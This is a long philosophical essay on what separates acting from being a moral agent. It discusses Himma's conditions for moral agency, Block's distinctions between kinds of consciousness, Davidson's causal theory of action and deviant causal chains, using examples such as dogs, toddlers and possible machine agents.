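# Agency and Moral Agency: The Difference Between Acting and Being Subject to Moral Requirements

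## What it is to act and what it is to be bound by morality

In philosophy, an agent is a being that can act. A moral agent is an agent that has moral obligations and whom others can fairly call to account for breaking them. An ordinary adult is both, so everyday talk doesn't need the distinction. We need it for dogs, small children, companies and some computer programs, which all seem to do things, though it is doubtful that we can fairly blame them. Philosophers of action have mostly studied agents in general, and moral philosophers have studied moral agents. Philosophers disagree about how the two notions are related, partly because they use some words in more than one sense.

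### What happens to someone and what someone does

A doctor taps a man just below the kneecap with a rubber hammer, and the man's lower leg swings forward. A minute later he kicks on purpose, to show that the leg is fine. The two movements may look much alike, but the kick is something he did, whereas the jerk merely happened in him. The tap stretched a muscle, and a spinal reflex made the muscle contract, whatever he wanted at the time. He can say why he kicked, but he may need the doctor to explain why his knee jerked.

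An action is something an agent does, as opposed to something that merely happens in or to it. Most cases are easy to classify. In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, Ferrero counts a nosebleed, falling asleep and a tumble in a gust of wind as things that happen to a person, and getting up again, talking with friends and building a house as things a person does. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, notes that we explain the two differently. If John blinks because of sand in his eye, or falls because someone shoved him, we cite only the physical cause. If he drinks a glass of milk, we cite his fear that he was dehydrating and his belief that milk would quench his thirst.

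Verbs don't reliably show whether someone has acted. "He kicked" and "he blinked" have the same grammar, and Brey denies that breathing is an action even though it is, loosely speaking, something we do. Acting doesn't seem to require visible movement either. Someone who keeps quiet to protect a friend has arguably acted, and so has someone who works out a sum in her head. People also do things they never meant to do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, a person turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. On the usual view, alerting the burglar is still something she did, because she turned on the light on purpose. By contrast, if a knee-jerk reflex makes someone's foot knock over a lamp, no purposeful act lies behind the accident.

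Some cases are hard to classify. Ferrero lists sneezing, laughing at a clown and acting under a compulsion, and suggests that they puzzle us because they share some features with clear cases of doing. That seems right, and the existence of unclear cases is no reason to think that there is no difference between a kick and a reflex.

Philosophers generally define an agent as a being with the capacity to act, but this definition is of little use without an account of acting. Defining an agent as whatever makes things happen is too broad, since it would include the sun when it burns someone's skin and vinegar when it curdles milk. Ferrero gives both examples and, for this reason, does not offer a definition at the outset. Hardly anyone doubts that ordinary adults are agents, and many philosophers would include dogs and exclude trees, as Himma does in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the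 Criteria for Moral Agency*. Many hold that a movement is an act only if mental states such as beliefs and desires cause it in the right way, while others count bacteria as minimal agents.

### Moral agents and moral patients

A dog that chases a stranger down the street is doing something, and it may even have reasons. But Ferrero argues that the dog does not recognise them as reasons, so nobody can ask it to justify the chase, and holding it accountable would be out of place. We do expect a human pursuer to justify the chase, and if she can't, we expect her to stop or to answer for what she has already done.

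The human pursuer is a moral agent, meaning an agent that is subject to moral requirements and that others can hold accountable under them. A being is *bound* if it has a moral obligation, whether or not it meets that obligation. It is *accountable* if others would be justified in making demands of it, or in blaming or punishing it for what it did.

In *Freedom of the Will* (1754), the American theologian Jonathan Edwards defined a moral agent as a being capable of actions that are good or evil in a moral sense. He thought such a being needs a sense of good and evil and the capacity to let moral considerations influence what it does. The sun does great good by warming the earth, and a fire that burns down half a city does great harm, but neither acts in a way that is morally good or evil. Edwards said the same of animals, which he took to act from instinct.

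Haksar (1998), in *Moral agents*, gives a modern account on which moral agents are accountable for at least some of their conduct, have duties and obligations, and are therefore open to praise and blame. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, objects that this account combines several features that might occur separately, and that Haksar does not make clear whether a moral agent needs all of them. The objection is fair, since a being could perhaps have a duty and yet not be a fit target for blame when it fails in that duty. "Bound" and "accountable" should therefore not be assumed to be synonyms.

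A moral patient is a being to whom others can owe moral duties, whether or not it has any duties itself. "Patient" here has its old sense of one who is acted on, though Haksar prefers "recipient". A newborn's parents ought to feed it, and everybody ought to refrain from hurting it, for its own sake and not only for the sake of the people who love it. But the newborn has no duties to anyone, so it wrongs no one even if its crying keeps the neighbors awake for a month. It is therefore a moral patient and not a moral agent. An ordinary adult is both, since it would be wrong to hit her without cause and equally wrong for her to do that to someone else.

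The example has to be a newborn because there is disagreement about whether older children are moral agents. Semler holds that toddlers are agents but not yet moral agents, since they can act but lack moral concepts. Cabezas argues in *Are Children Moral Agents?* (2026) that children do meet the conditions for moral agency.

Moral theories also disagree about how far moral agents and moral patients overlap. According to Haksar, Kantians hold that they are the same group, because only persons have duties and only persons are owed anything for their own sakes. On this view, cruelty to a dog is wrong because it may indirectly harm persons. Utilitarians give moral weight to every being that can feel, so they count the dog as a moral patient but not a moral agent. Haksar doubts that there could be a moral agent that is not a moral patient, which would have duties to others but be owed nothing,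 unless we stretch "moral agent" to include unfeeling things such as robots and corporations. In the doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) finds that most writers share this doubt, but sees no obvious reason to rule the possibility out in advance. It seems sensible not to settle the question by definition. If moral agency turns out to require feeling, then every moral agent will be a moral patient on most views, but that would be a result of the inquiry.

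### Two senses of "moral"

Frankena (1973), in *Ethics*, separates two uses of the word "moral". Sometimes it means morally right or morally good, and its opposite is "immoral". In phrases like "moral problem", "moral argument" and "moral code", it means only "having to do with morality", and its opposite is "nonmoral". "Moral agent" uses the word in this second sense, so calling someone a moral agent is not a compliment.

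In "moral agent", as in "moral problem", the word "moral" is used to classify rather than to praise. A murderer is not moral in the praising sense, but he is a moral agent because he is the kind of being whose conduct can be right or wrong and who can deserve blame for it. If he were not, he could not be guilty of murder. A falling roof tile can also kill a passer-by, but nobody holds it morally responsible.

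Haksar draws a similar contrast between a two-year-old and Stalin. We tell a two-year-old that it ought not to kill, and we might even punish it if the punishment did some good. But nobody thinks it would be fair for the child to suffer in an afterlife for what it had done, as it might be fair for Stalin to suffer if he was a moral agent. If he turned out not to be one, he would have a defence.

The word "expect" has the same ambiguity. Brey writes that people expect moral agents to behave morally, but adds that this is not a prediction. Even though we know that people often lie and cheat, we expect honesty of them in the sense that we think they ought to be honest and find dishonesty unacceptable.

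### Having a capacity and using it

Agency is a capacity, and people keep their capacities while they are not using them, just as a pianist on holiday can still play the piano. A sleeping woman is therefore still an agent, even though she is doing little or nothing. Ferrero makes this point about people who are temporarily unconscious, and distinguishes being an agent, as a kind of being, from playing the role of agent in a particular event. If somebody lifts the sleeping woman's arm, she is still an agent in the first sense, but she does not play the role of agent in that event because she did not move her arm.

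Moral agency works the same way. She still owes her sister money while she sleeps, and she is still to blame for any lie she told yesterday. She differs from the newborn, even if it is also asleep, because she can keep or break a promise when she wakes up. The newborn can acquire that capacity but will not have it for some years.

The distinction matters for arguments about what moral agents must be like, because what is required to have the capacity may not be required each time it is used. Drivers often brake without noticing it, and most people would accept that this is still an act. It does not follow that something which never noticed anything could be a driver, let alone a careless one. Semler observes that several philosophers who play down the role of consciousness have asked only whether it must accompany each morally significant act. Whether a being that is never conscious could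 be a moral agent is a separate and much harder question.

### Intentional states and consciousness

Philosophers use "intentional" in a technical sense that often misleads people at first. An intentional state is a mental state that is about something. A man waiting to see a doctor about his knee may believe that she is running late, hope that his leg is all right and fear a long course of physiotherapy. These states are about the doctor, the leg and the physiotherapy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry traces the term to the Latin *tendere* and suggests the picture of a bow that the mind aims at its targets. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy. He noticed that what a mental state is about need not exist. A reader can love Anna Karenina, for example, although she is fictional. This makes aboutness an odd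 sort of relation, since a relation such as kissing requires both people to exist.

Intending to do something is one intentional state among many. A man's intention to kick is about kicking, which makes it an intentional state like his hopes and fears. But intentions have a special role in bringing about actions. An intention to kick normally leads to a kick unless he changes his mind or something stops him, whereas he can hope for sunshine without being disposed to do anything. In everyday use, "intentional" means "on purpose". A philosopher who says that every agent must have intentional states means that agents must have beliefs, desires or the like, not that they must make plans or always act on purpose.

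The word "conscious" has caused similar trouble. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, called consciousness a mongrel concept and separated two things that people mean by it. Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, such as tasting coffee or having a toothache. Block thought that no one could define it without circularity, so he offered synonyms and examples instead. Access consciousness is easier to define. On Block's definition, which Stoljar quotes in full in *In Praise of Poise*, a state is access conscious if its content is ready for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech.

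Block's main illustration is blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the primary visual cortex. Experimenters flash a line in the blind part of a patient's visual field and ask what he saw. He says he saw nothing, but some patients are reliably right when told to guess whether the line was vertical or horizontal. So information about the line is somewhere in the brain and can influence an answer, but the patient cannot reason from it or act on it of his own accord. He lacks access consciousness of the line. As far as anyone can tell, he has no experience of it either. Block therefore warned against using blindsight to show what experience is for, since the patient's difficulties might be due to the lack of access alone.

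To ask whether access consciousness could exist without experience, philosophers imagine a "zombie", a being that processes information exactly as a human does but has no experiences. In Semler's description, it might scream and pull its hand back from a hot stove without feeling any pain. It is unclear whether such a being is possible, and Block thought in 1995 that too little was known about experience to judge. The thought experiment still helps clarify the debate about moral agents. Semler takes it as obvious that a moral agent needs access consciousness, since a being that could not use what it knew could hardly act on moral considerations. The dispute is over whether a moral agent must also have experiences.

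### The two questions

What does it take to act, and what more, if anything, does it take to be bound by morality and accountable for what one does? On one view, nothing more is needed, because anything that acts is already subject to moral requirements.

How we define acting determines what counts as a deed, which affects how we explain an event and how we respond to it in the moment. Ferrero remarks that it would be a mistake to dodge a chasing dog as though it were a flying ball, since the dog can turn to follow its target and the ball cannot. How we define being bound by morality and accountable determines whom we may fairly blame. Adults are blamed for wrongdoing by default unless they have an excuse or exemption, so a standard that is too demanding would excuse people who knew exactly what they were doing, while one that is too lax would condemn beings that could not have known better.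 If a man's reflex kick bruises his doctor's shin, he has not done anything to her. A two-year-old who kicks her in a temper has acted, but it would be unfair for her to blame the child as she would blame the man for doing the same.

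## Himma's account of agents and moral agents

Kenneth Einar Himma presented his account at a conference in 2007 and published it in 2009. He defines an agent, then says what an agent must be capable of to be a moral agent. He wanted to know whether a computer could ever be a moral agent, but he explains his definitions with people, dogs and trees, and they are just as useful for questions that don't involve computers.

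### How standard the account is

Himma describes his claims about the concept of moral agency as comparatively uncontroversial and does not offer a new theory. He presents his list of what a moral agent needs as the view philosophers generally hold. He also cites the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which defines moral agents as those whom we expect to meet the demands of morality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia, which defines a moral agent as an agent open to ascriptions of responsibility.

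If Himma is right about what most philosophers think, anyone who rejects his definitions should explain why so many people have accepted them. A summary can't have much authority beyond that, because it describes how philosophers use "agent" and "moral agent" without showing that they have good reasons to do so. A critic can therefore object that the view isn't standard, or that it is standard but mistaken.

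The first objection has some force against the definition of an agent. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, says the mainstream position is that agents need intentional states, such as beliefs and desires. The *Agency* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a standard conception and a standard theory of agency, but adds that there are alternatives, and that beings incapable of intentional action seem able to show genuine agency. Pacherie (2026) thinks philosophers have tended to model agency on human intentional action, and that this makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler agents. Himma's definition is therefore common, but philosophers haven't settled on it.

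His conditions for moral agency are harder to assess in this way. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, review the debate about whether machines could be moral agents and find a "standard view" much like Himma's, on which a moral agent must be rational and conscious and have free will or autonomy. But they note that the major figures in the general debate on moral responsibility are mostly absent from this one. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, and Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, both draw on Himma's summary for what they call the standard account, so their use of the label is not independent evidence that it is correct.

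### What it takes to be an agent

According to Himma's 2009 paper, as quoted by Gudmunsen, something is an agent if and only if it "can instantiate intentional mental states capable of directly causing a performance". To instantiate a state is to be in it. A woman who wants soup is in a state that is about soup, and this state can cause her to heat some up. That makes her an agent, and she remains one when she isn't hungry, because the definition requires only that she *can* be in such a state.

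According to Tollon, Himma uses eating and digesting to distinguish acts from other doings. A person decides to eat lunch and could have decided to skip it, but her stomach digests the food whatever she wants. Digesting, like breathing, is something she does only in a loose sense. Eating is an act and digesting is not, because a mental state about the food explains only the eating.

"Intentional" has its technical sense here. Tollon suggests this is because doing something "on purpose" in the everyday sense seems to require some command of language, so a definition built on that sense would exclude dogs and cats. In the technical sense, a dog qualifies if it can want a ball and go after it.

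The word "directly" is presumably there to attribute each act to the right agent. If a man wants the window open and asks his son to open it, the man's wish leads to that result only through the son, so opening the window is the son's act.

"Performance" is the least clear word in the definition. The thought of lunch can make someone's mouth water. The thought is about something and seems to cause the watering without anyone else's help, but salivating, like digesting, is not an act. Perhaps a "performance" is by definition the kind of thing that can be an act, in which case we have to know what an act is before we can apply the definition. Or perhaps the thought doesn't cause the watering directly in Himma's sense, in which case we need to know what that sense is. This problem matters a good deal for deciding which events are acts, but less for deciding which beings are agents, which is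 the definition's purpose, because someone whose mouth waters at the thought of lunch can also do things that are clearly acts, such as making lunch.

Himma uses a tree as an example of a living thing that is not an agent. A tree grows leaves, but not by performing any act, since it doesn't want leaves and has no beliefs about how to get them. Growing leaves is like digesting lunch in that neither is an act, but a person performs an act by eating the lunch, and a tree does nothing comparable.

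Himma holds that people and dogs are both agents because both perform acts, but that only people are *rational* agents, because only people can deliberate on reasons. A dog that wants to go out may scratch at the door, but it does not weigh the reasons for going out against the reasons for staying in. According to Coeckelbergh's summary of the 2007 version, agency requires neither rationality nor freedom. The mental state behind an act may have been caused by something outside the agent, and the decision may be foolish. A man whose phobia drives him out of the room when he sees a spider has still acted, whereas a man whose friends carry him out has not.

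Tollon objects that people often act without conscious deliberation or planning, as when they drive a car or ride a bicycle, and that the account would have to deny that these are cases of human agency. The account does not seem to imply this. A cyclist may not be thinking about cycling, but she wants to get to work and believes that this is the road, and she would turn round if she remembered that it was her day off. Those are intentional states, and they explain why she is pedalling. Tollon's objection is stronger when applied to the small movements that make up the ride, such as shifting her weight at every bend, because it is not obvious that she has a belief or a desire about each shift.

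### Natural and artificial agents

Himma also divides agents into natural and artificial ones. A natural agent is one whose existence can be explained by purely biological processes. People and dogs are natural agents because they come from biological reproduction, and Himma infers that they are biologically alive. An artificial agent is one that intentional agents have manufactured out of pre-existing materials external to themselves. The 'external' condition is probably meant to exclude children, whom parents also make, in a sense, but not from external materials.

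The distinction between natural and artificial things concerns where they came from and is independent of whether they can act. A tree is natural and a hammer is artificial, and neither is an agent. A dog is a natural agent. Himma says that a sophisticated computer would be an artificial agent if it met the same test the dog meets.

The two classes may not cover every case. If biologists one day assembled an animal cell by cell, they would have manufactured it from materials external to themselves, but it would be as alive as any other animal. Himma's definitions would seem to make it artificial, since biological processes alone wouldn't explain why it exists. Whichever class it belonged to, it would be an agent if it could want food and go and get it.

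Some philosophers do think that origin matters. Behdadi and Munthe discuss Deborah Johnson's argument that computer systems will always be products of human behaviour and decisions, however independently they come to operate, and that this counts against their being moral agents. Himma's definition of an agent is consistent with either accepting or rejecting this argument.

### Whether only living things can be agents

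Tollon nonetheless calls the standard account, as Himma presents it, the "Complex Carbonist Account of Agency", because it implies that only sufficiently complex carbon-based creatures can be agents. Tollon argues that the mental states that make something an agent must be conscious, since an agent must be able to grasp its reasons from the inside, and that, according to the standard account, only biological beings are conscious in the required sense. It would follow that no machine can be an agent, and therefore that none can be a moral agent.

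Himma does not take the second step. He says that highly sophisticated computers might be artificial agents, and Coeckelbergh quotes a similar remark from the 2007 version. Behdadi and Munthe report that he thinks machines could be conscious if they were sophisticated enough and sufficiently similar to typical human beings. Himma does argue that a moral agent must be conscious, so for him an artificial moral agent is possible only if a machine can be conscious, and he leaves that question open.

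Tollon partly concedes the point, allowing that the standard account may not strictly require agents to be carbon-based. A footnote suggests that a humanoid machine that worked as a human being does might one day qualify. But Tollon then says that the account rules out machine agency, which is a stronger claim than the concession allows. It would be fairer to object that the account excludes machines without mental states, some of which many people would like to call agents.

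Behdadi and Munthe at one point misread Himma in the opposite way, listing him among those who think that moral responsibility may require consciousness but moral agency does not. However, Himma writes in his abstract that it is reasonable to think that every capacity a moral agent needs presupposes consciousness.

Himma's definition of an agent requires intentional states but doesn't say what it takes to have one, so it leaves open how many machines are agents. Gudmunsen argues that a system has intentional states if it has states that play the right functional role. On that view, a robot vacuum cleaner that stores a map of the room and adapts its route to the map would already be an agent. Someone who thinks that beliefs and desires must be conscious could accept Himma's definition and still deny that the vacuum cleaner is an agent.

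### From moral standards to accountability

Himma holds that moral standards *govern* the behaviour of moral agents only. In his sense, standards can govern behaviour without controlling it, much as a speed limit applies to a driver who is breaking it. If moral standards govern someone's behaviour, she has moral duties, meaning that she should be guided by those standards and that it is appropriate to evaluate her behaviour under them. Himma adds that anything subject to moral standards is accountable, or morally responsible, for its behaviour under them.

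Being evaluated under a standard does not by itself make someone accountable for meeting it. Judges at a dog show may mark a poodle down for its coat under the breed standard, but they don't hold the poodle accountable for the coat. Himma says that we can evaluate moral agents under moral standards, but he also says that these standards *should guide* them, and nobody thinks the breed standard should guide the poodle. If someone should have followed a standard and ignored it, it is at least natural to think that others may ask her why. Himma treats the connection between having duties and being accountable as part of the concept of moral agency and does not argue for it separately, though some philosophers deny that every being with duties is accountable.

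Gudmunsen thinks Himma should be read as requiring only that a moral agent have the *capacity* to be responsible for something, though the account could easily be read as requiring actual responsibility. Gudmunsen's reading is surely better. A woman who was in another town during a bank robbery is not responsible for the robbery, but she is a moral agent, and we would hold her responsible if she had taken part.

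### The two capacities

Himma says that moral standards govern an agent's behaviour if it has the capacity to choose its acts freely and the capacity to know right from wrong. He holds that these capacities are necessary and jointly sufficient for moral agency, so an agent that has both is a moral agent even if it is not human.

Himma says little about what free choice involves. He writes that a being that freely chooses its behaviour must, at the very least, be the direct cause of it. A being has not chosen freely if something else directly causes its behaviour, as when a drug throws someone into a rage he is helpless to resist.

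This minimum does not obviously add anything to the definition of an agent, because an agent's own mental states can directly cause what it does. If a dog's desire for a bone causes it to dig, and we count the dog's desires as part of the dog, then the dog is the direct cause of its digging and has met the minimum. Free choice should therefore require something more, and in the 2007 version it does. According to Coeckelbergh, Himma says there that free choice requires the capacity to deliberate and presupposes rationality. In the published paper, deliberation is a separate condition. Behdadi and Munthe quote a definition on which a moral agent is an agent that can make free choices, can deliberate "about what one ought to do", and can understand moral rules and apply them correctly in paradigm cases. This definition lists three capacities instead of two, but it matters more that deliberation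 is required in both versions, because Himma thinks dogs can't deliberate.

The other capacity is traditionally called knowing the difference between right and wrong. Himma uses it to explain why we do not punish someone whose psychosis prevents her from understanding the moral character of what she is doing. He divides this capacity into four abilities. Suppose a man selling a used car knows that the brakes are failing and is wondering whether to tell the buyer.

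First, he needs a minimally adequate understanding of moral concepts such as good, bad, obligatory, wrong and permissible, which requires being able to form and use concepts in general. If "wrong" means nothing to him, or means only "likely to get me into trouble", he can't ask himself whether it would be wrong to keep quiet.

On Himma's account, a moral agent must also grasp some basic moral principles. His example is that it is wrong to harm people intentionally unless they have done something wrong that warrants it, a principle he thinks may well be accepted in every culture. Grasping a principle presumably does not require agreeing with it. A strict pacifist rejects the exception for wrongdoers but understands the principle at least as well as those who accept it.

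The seller then has to pick out the facts that make one rule relevant and another irrelevant. Himma says that a moral agent must be able to see that rules against harming people are relevant when someone points a loaded gun at a person's head and pulls the trigger. Likewise, the seller must see that the state of the brakes, unlike the color of the seats, bears on whether he may keep quiet. A seller could know that it is wrong to endanger people and still miss this if it never occurred to him that selling a car could endanger anyone.

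Finally, he must be able to apply the rules correctly to paradigm situations, the clear cases that Himma says constitute the meaning of a rule. Someone with this ability can work out that the rule against murder prohibits setting fire to a person. Once the seller has seen that the brakes matter, he must be able to conclude that it would be wrong to say they are fine.

This is a modest standard. Himma requires correct answers only in clear cases, so two doctors who disagree about euthanasia can both meet it, even though one of them must be wrong if there is a right answer. It is also a standard for being a moral agent at all, so someone can meet it and still have an excuse for a particular act. Coeckelbergh compares Himma's conditions with Aristotle's, which require a responsible agent to act freely and to know what he is doing, but the two sets of conditions differ slightly. A nurse who gives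 a patient the wrong drug because somebody switched the labels is a moral agent who knows right from wrong, but she is probably not to blame because she does not know what she is doing.

All four abilities concern concepts, principles and rules, which some writers think gives a lopsided picture of morality. Coeckelbergh complains that the account leaves out moral imagination, which we use to foresee consequences, think of new options and put ourselves in someone else's place. Himma's third ability may involve this kind of imagination, since it is hard to see that failing brakes matter without picturing what could happen to the buyer. Gudmunsen goes further, requiring that a moral agent be able to respond to moral reasons (considerations that count morally for or against doing something) but not that it understand them in conceptual terms. He imagines a person who cannot speak and has no conceptual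 grasp of his reasons, but whose sympathy, or skill in imitating others, reliably leads him to respond to moral reasons. Gudmunsen thinks this person meets the requirement, though on Himma's account he lacks the first of the four abilities.

### A tree, a dog, a toddler and an adult

A tree is not an agent under Himma's definition because it has no mental states to cause anything. Since only an agent can be a moral agent, there is no need to ask about a tree's choices or moral knowledge.

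A dog that steals a sausage from the table because it wants it is an agent. It may even meet the minimum for free choice, since nobody made it take the sausage. But on Himma's view it can't deliberate on reasons, which the published definition requires, and it presumably has no concept of wrongness. If it slinks away when its owner comes in, that would show moral knowledge only if the dog thought it had done wrong. It may just have learned that its owner shouts when it takes sausages.

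A two-year-old who bites her brother to get a toy truck is also an agent, because she wants the truck and has noticed that biting works. It is less obvious whether she is a moral agent than whether the dog is. She can say "bad", and she may know that people call biting bad. If that is all she knows, she lacks an adequate concept of wrongness, and so lacks the first of the four abilities. Even if she has the concept, she may not see that the rule against hurting people applies to dropping a brick off a balcony. Coeckelbergh asks whether very young children are moral agents in this sense but does not answer. Gudmunsen says that children are not moral agents but become them at a certain point.

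It is hard to say when that point comes. A child acquires the four abilities gradually, and probably at different times, while Gudmunsen treats moral agency as a status that one either has or lacks. Himma requires a "minimally adequate" understanding of moral concepts, which implies a threshold but does not specify where it lies. This need not be an error in the account, since we also have to set a voting age even though children mature gradually.

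An ordinary adult passes at every stage. She acts on her beliefs and desires, she can deliberate and choose, and she knows that it is wrong to set fire to people. She would pass even if she didn't care what was right, as long as she understood it. Gudmunsen similarly says of his own condition that someone who is able to respond to moral reasons but refuses to is still a moral agent. But adults can lose moral agency through dementia or brain damage, and on Himma's account they would also lose it through a psychosis that destroyed their understanding of right and wrong.

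### The premises in dispute

Himma's account commits him to at least seven claims that philosophers have reason to dispute:

1. Nothing is an agent unless it can have intentional mental states that directly cause what it does.
2. Some agents, such as dogs, have no moral duties.
3. Whatever has moral duties is accountable for whether it fulfils them.
4. A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely.
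5. A moral agent must know right from wrong, in the sense of having all four abilities.
6. An agent with the capacities in 4 and 5 needs nothing further to be a moral agent.
7. Nothing can have those capacities without being conscious.

Claims 6 and 7 are consistent. Himma notes that his conditions do not mention consciousness, but he thinks any being that met them would already have to be conscious, so consciousness is not a separate condition.

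Someone can reject the first claim and keep the others. She would count more things as agents, perhaps including bacteria, but would say of most of them, as Himma says of dogs, that they are not moral agents. Rejecting the third claim would be more disruptive, because there could then be beings that have duties but aren't accountable. We would have to ask whether free choice and moral knowledge are each needed for having duties or only for being open to blame. Himma doesn't need to ask this, because on his view anything that has duties is also accountable.

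The first claim still affects the rest, because Himma holds that only an agent can be a moral agent. Suppose a company has no mental states of its own. If the first claim is true, the company is not an agent, and it is pointless to ask whether it knows right from wrong. That question is worth asking only if the claim is false, because the company may then be an agent.

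## The case that acting requires mental states

Himma's first claim, that an agent must have mental states that can cause what it does, is much older than the rest of his account. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume all held something like it. In the twentieth century Ludwig Wittgenstein noted that whenever someone raises an arm, the arm goes up, and asked what remains of the raising once we take that movement away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry gives a common reading of this question, as asking how raising an arm differs from a movement such as the arm going up because somebody tickles its sleeping owner. Most philosophers of action look for the difference in the person's mind, and most start from the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson.

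### One act, several descriptions

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe describes a man moving his arm up and down at a pump. If we ask why, he can say he is pumping water, and if we ask why he is doing that, he can say he is refilling the tank that supplies a house. Each answer describes the same act more fully. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe used the question "Why?" to pick out intentional actions, and added tests to exclude cases like a gasp at a snake's hiss, which has a mental cause but is not intentional.

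Suppose the pump is also squeaking, and the man hasn't noticed. With the same movements, he is pumping water on purpose and making a noise without meaning to. Similarly, Oedipus struck a man on purpose and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his father. An act is therefore intentional only *under a description*.

Building on this idea, Davidson held that an event is someone's act if it is intentional under at least one description. His *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), which collects papers dating back to 1963, gives the original version of the burglar example. Flipping a switch, turning on a light, illuminating a room and unknowingly alerting a prowler are one act with four descriptions. Alerting the prowler is an act because it is the same event as flipping the switch, which is intentional.

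Davidson's criterion gives sensible results for accidents. A man who spills his coffee on purpose has acted. If he spills it thinking it is tea, spilling the coffee is unintentional but still his act, because he meant to empty the cup. If somebody jogs his hand, however, he has not acted, because the spill was not something he did on purpose under any description. The criterion also covers mistakes that nobody can make on purpose, such as misreading a sign. To misread a sign, one must be reading it, and one does that intentionally.

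Philosophers disagree about how many acts there are in the burglar case. Alvin Goldman held that turning on the light *generates* a further act of alerting the burglar. Davidson thought this multiplies acts needlessly. When a queen pours poison into a king's ear, she has nothing left to do after she has moved her hand, even if he takes an hour to die. Davidson concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature", though he later warned that the remark is misleading out of context. Unintentional acts depend on intentional ones on either way of counting, so the argument that acting requires mental states does not depend on which is right.

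### Reasons as causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the name "standard conception" only for the view that acts derive from intentional acts. The "standard theory", or causal theory of action, also explains what makes an act intentional: the right mental states cause it in the right way. In 1963, Davidson held that these states were a desire or other favourable attitude towards acts of some kind, and a belief that this act is of that kind. He and many others later came to think that intentions are separate states with their own role.

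When Davidson first defended the causal theory, many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes, as *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts. A. I. Melden had argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect. A driver's desire to signal is not independent of her intentionally signalling, since she wouldn't be signalling intentionally without that desire. But the argument confuses events with descriptions of them. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the sun is still a cause of sunburn.

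Davidson also had an argument for the causal theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a man called Larry. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one at Gus the Barber. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make it reasonable to go, but suppose Larry goes only for the haircut. According to Davidson, the haircut is his reason because the desire for it, with the matching belief, caused him to go, whereas the desire for soda did not.

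A philosopher can accept the standard conception and reject this answer. Anscombe explained intentional action through people's special knowledge of what they are doing. Others, including Scott Sehon, explain it by the agent's purpose and deny that purposes work by causing movements. They can say that Larry went for the haircut because he would have gone even if Gus had sold no soda, and would have stayed at home if Gus had not cut hair. This distinguishes the two reasons but leaves open why these things are true of Larry, which the causal theory can readily explain. Himma's definition is causal, like Davidson's account, since it requires mental states that can *cause* a performance. A philosopher could therefore agree with Himma that only beings with minds act and still reject his definition.

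### From a point of view to a mind

The case for requiring mental states can be set out in four steps:

1. Acts differ from things that merely happen to or in a being.
2. What makes the difference is the agent's point of view, from which there is something to be said for what it does.
3. A point of view of this kind consists of beliefs, desires or intentions.
4. So only a being with beliefs, desires or intentions can act.

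Hardly anyone rejects the first step. The second does not require an agent to think that its act is wise or good. Davidson allows that a man might want all his life to drink a can of paint and never believe, even when he does it, that it is worth doing. Drinking the paint would still be his act, because something about it appealed to him.

Examples like the spilled coffee support the second step, since a film might show the same movement of the cup whether the man tipped it or somebody jogged him. But the two cases also differ in whether the man controls his hand. In ordinary human cases, control and a point of view nearly always come together, so these cases can't show which of them makes a movement an act. Some philosophers, such as Roderick Chisholm, answer instead that the agent herself causes what she does, rather than any state or event in her. Davidson objected that if this causing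 is an event separate from the act, we have to ask whether it is an act too. If it isn't separate, he argued, then to say that she caused her act is only to say that she performed it. Even if his objection succeeds, it doesn't follow that her point of view makes the difference, because control remains a rival explanation.

The third step depends on what beliefs and desires are. A cat that stalks a bird may have a point of view in some sense, but that would not settle whether it has beliefs.

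### Causal chains that go astray

The causal theory faces a difficulty that Davidson helped make famous. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hand loosens and the other man falls. The climber's desire and belief gave him a reason to let go, and they caused his hand to open. But he didn't let go on purpose, and he seems not to have acted at all.

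In an example from Chisholm, a nephew intends to kill his uncle for the inheritance. As he drives to his uncle's house, he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The nephew has acted, because he was driving the car. But he has not killed his uncle *intentionally*, even though he intended to kill him and this intention led to the death.

The word "directly" in Himma's definition does not exclude the climber's slip if it means only that nothing outside the agent takes over, as the drug does in Himma's example of helpless rage. Nobody drugged or pushed the climber, and his own thought caused his hand to open.

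Reading "directly" to mean that nothing comes between the mental state and the movement would exclude too much. It would exclude the climber's slip, because fright comes between the two, but it would also exclude every ordinary act, because nerve signals and muscle contractions come between a decision to let go and the opening of the hand.

A better reading would allow nerve signals between the mental state and the movement but exclude fright. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, Myles Brand and Alfred Mele proposed that the relevant mental state must be the *proximal* cause (roughly, the nearest one). On this proposal, the climber's desire is too far back in the chain because it works through his fright. But a direct route can go wrong too. A damaged nervous system might cause a man's intention to open his hand to set off a random spasm that happens to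 open it, with no fright in between. No suitable step is missing between the intention and the movement, yet the movement seems no more his act than the climber's slip was.

The nephew's case raises a different problem. If an intention had to cause a death directly for the agent to have killed someone, the queen would not have killed the king either, because the poison needed time to work. If the intention only has to cause the agent's bodily movements directly, then driving is the nephew's act, and on Davidson's way of counting actions he also killed his uncle, unintentionally. That is the right result, but requiring direct causation doesn't explain why the killing was unintentional. The usual explanation is that it did not go according to plan, because the nephew meant to kill his uncle at the house, not in an accident on the road.

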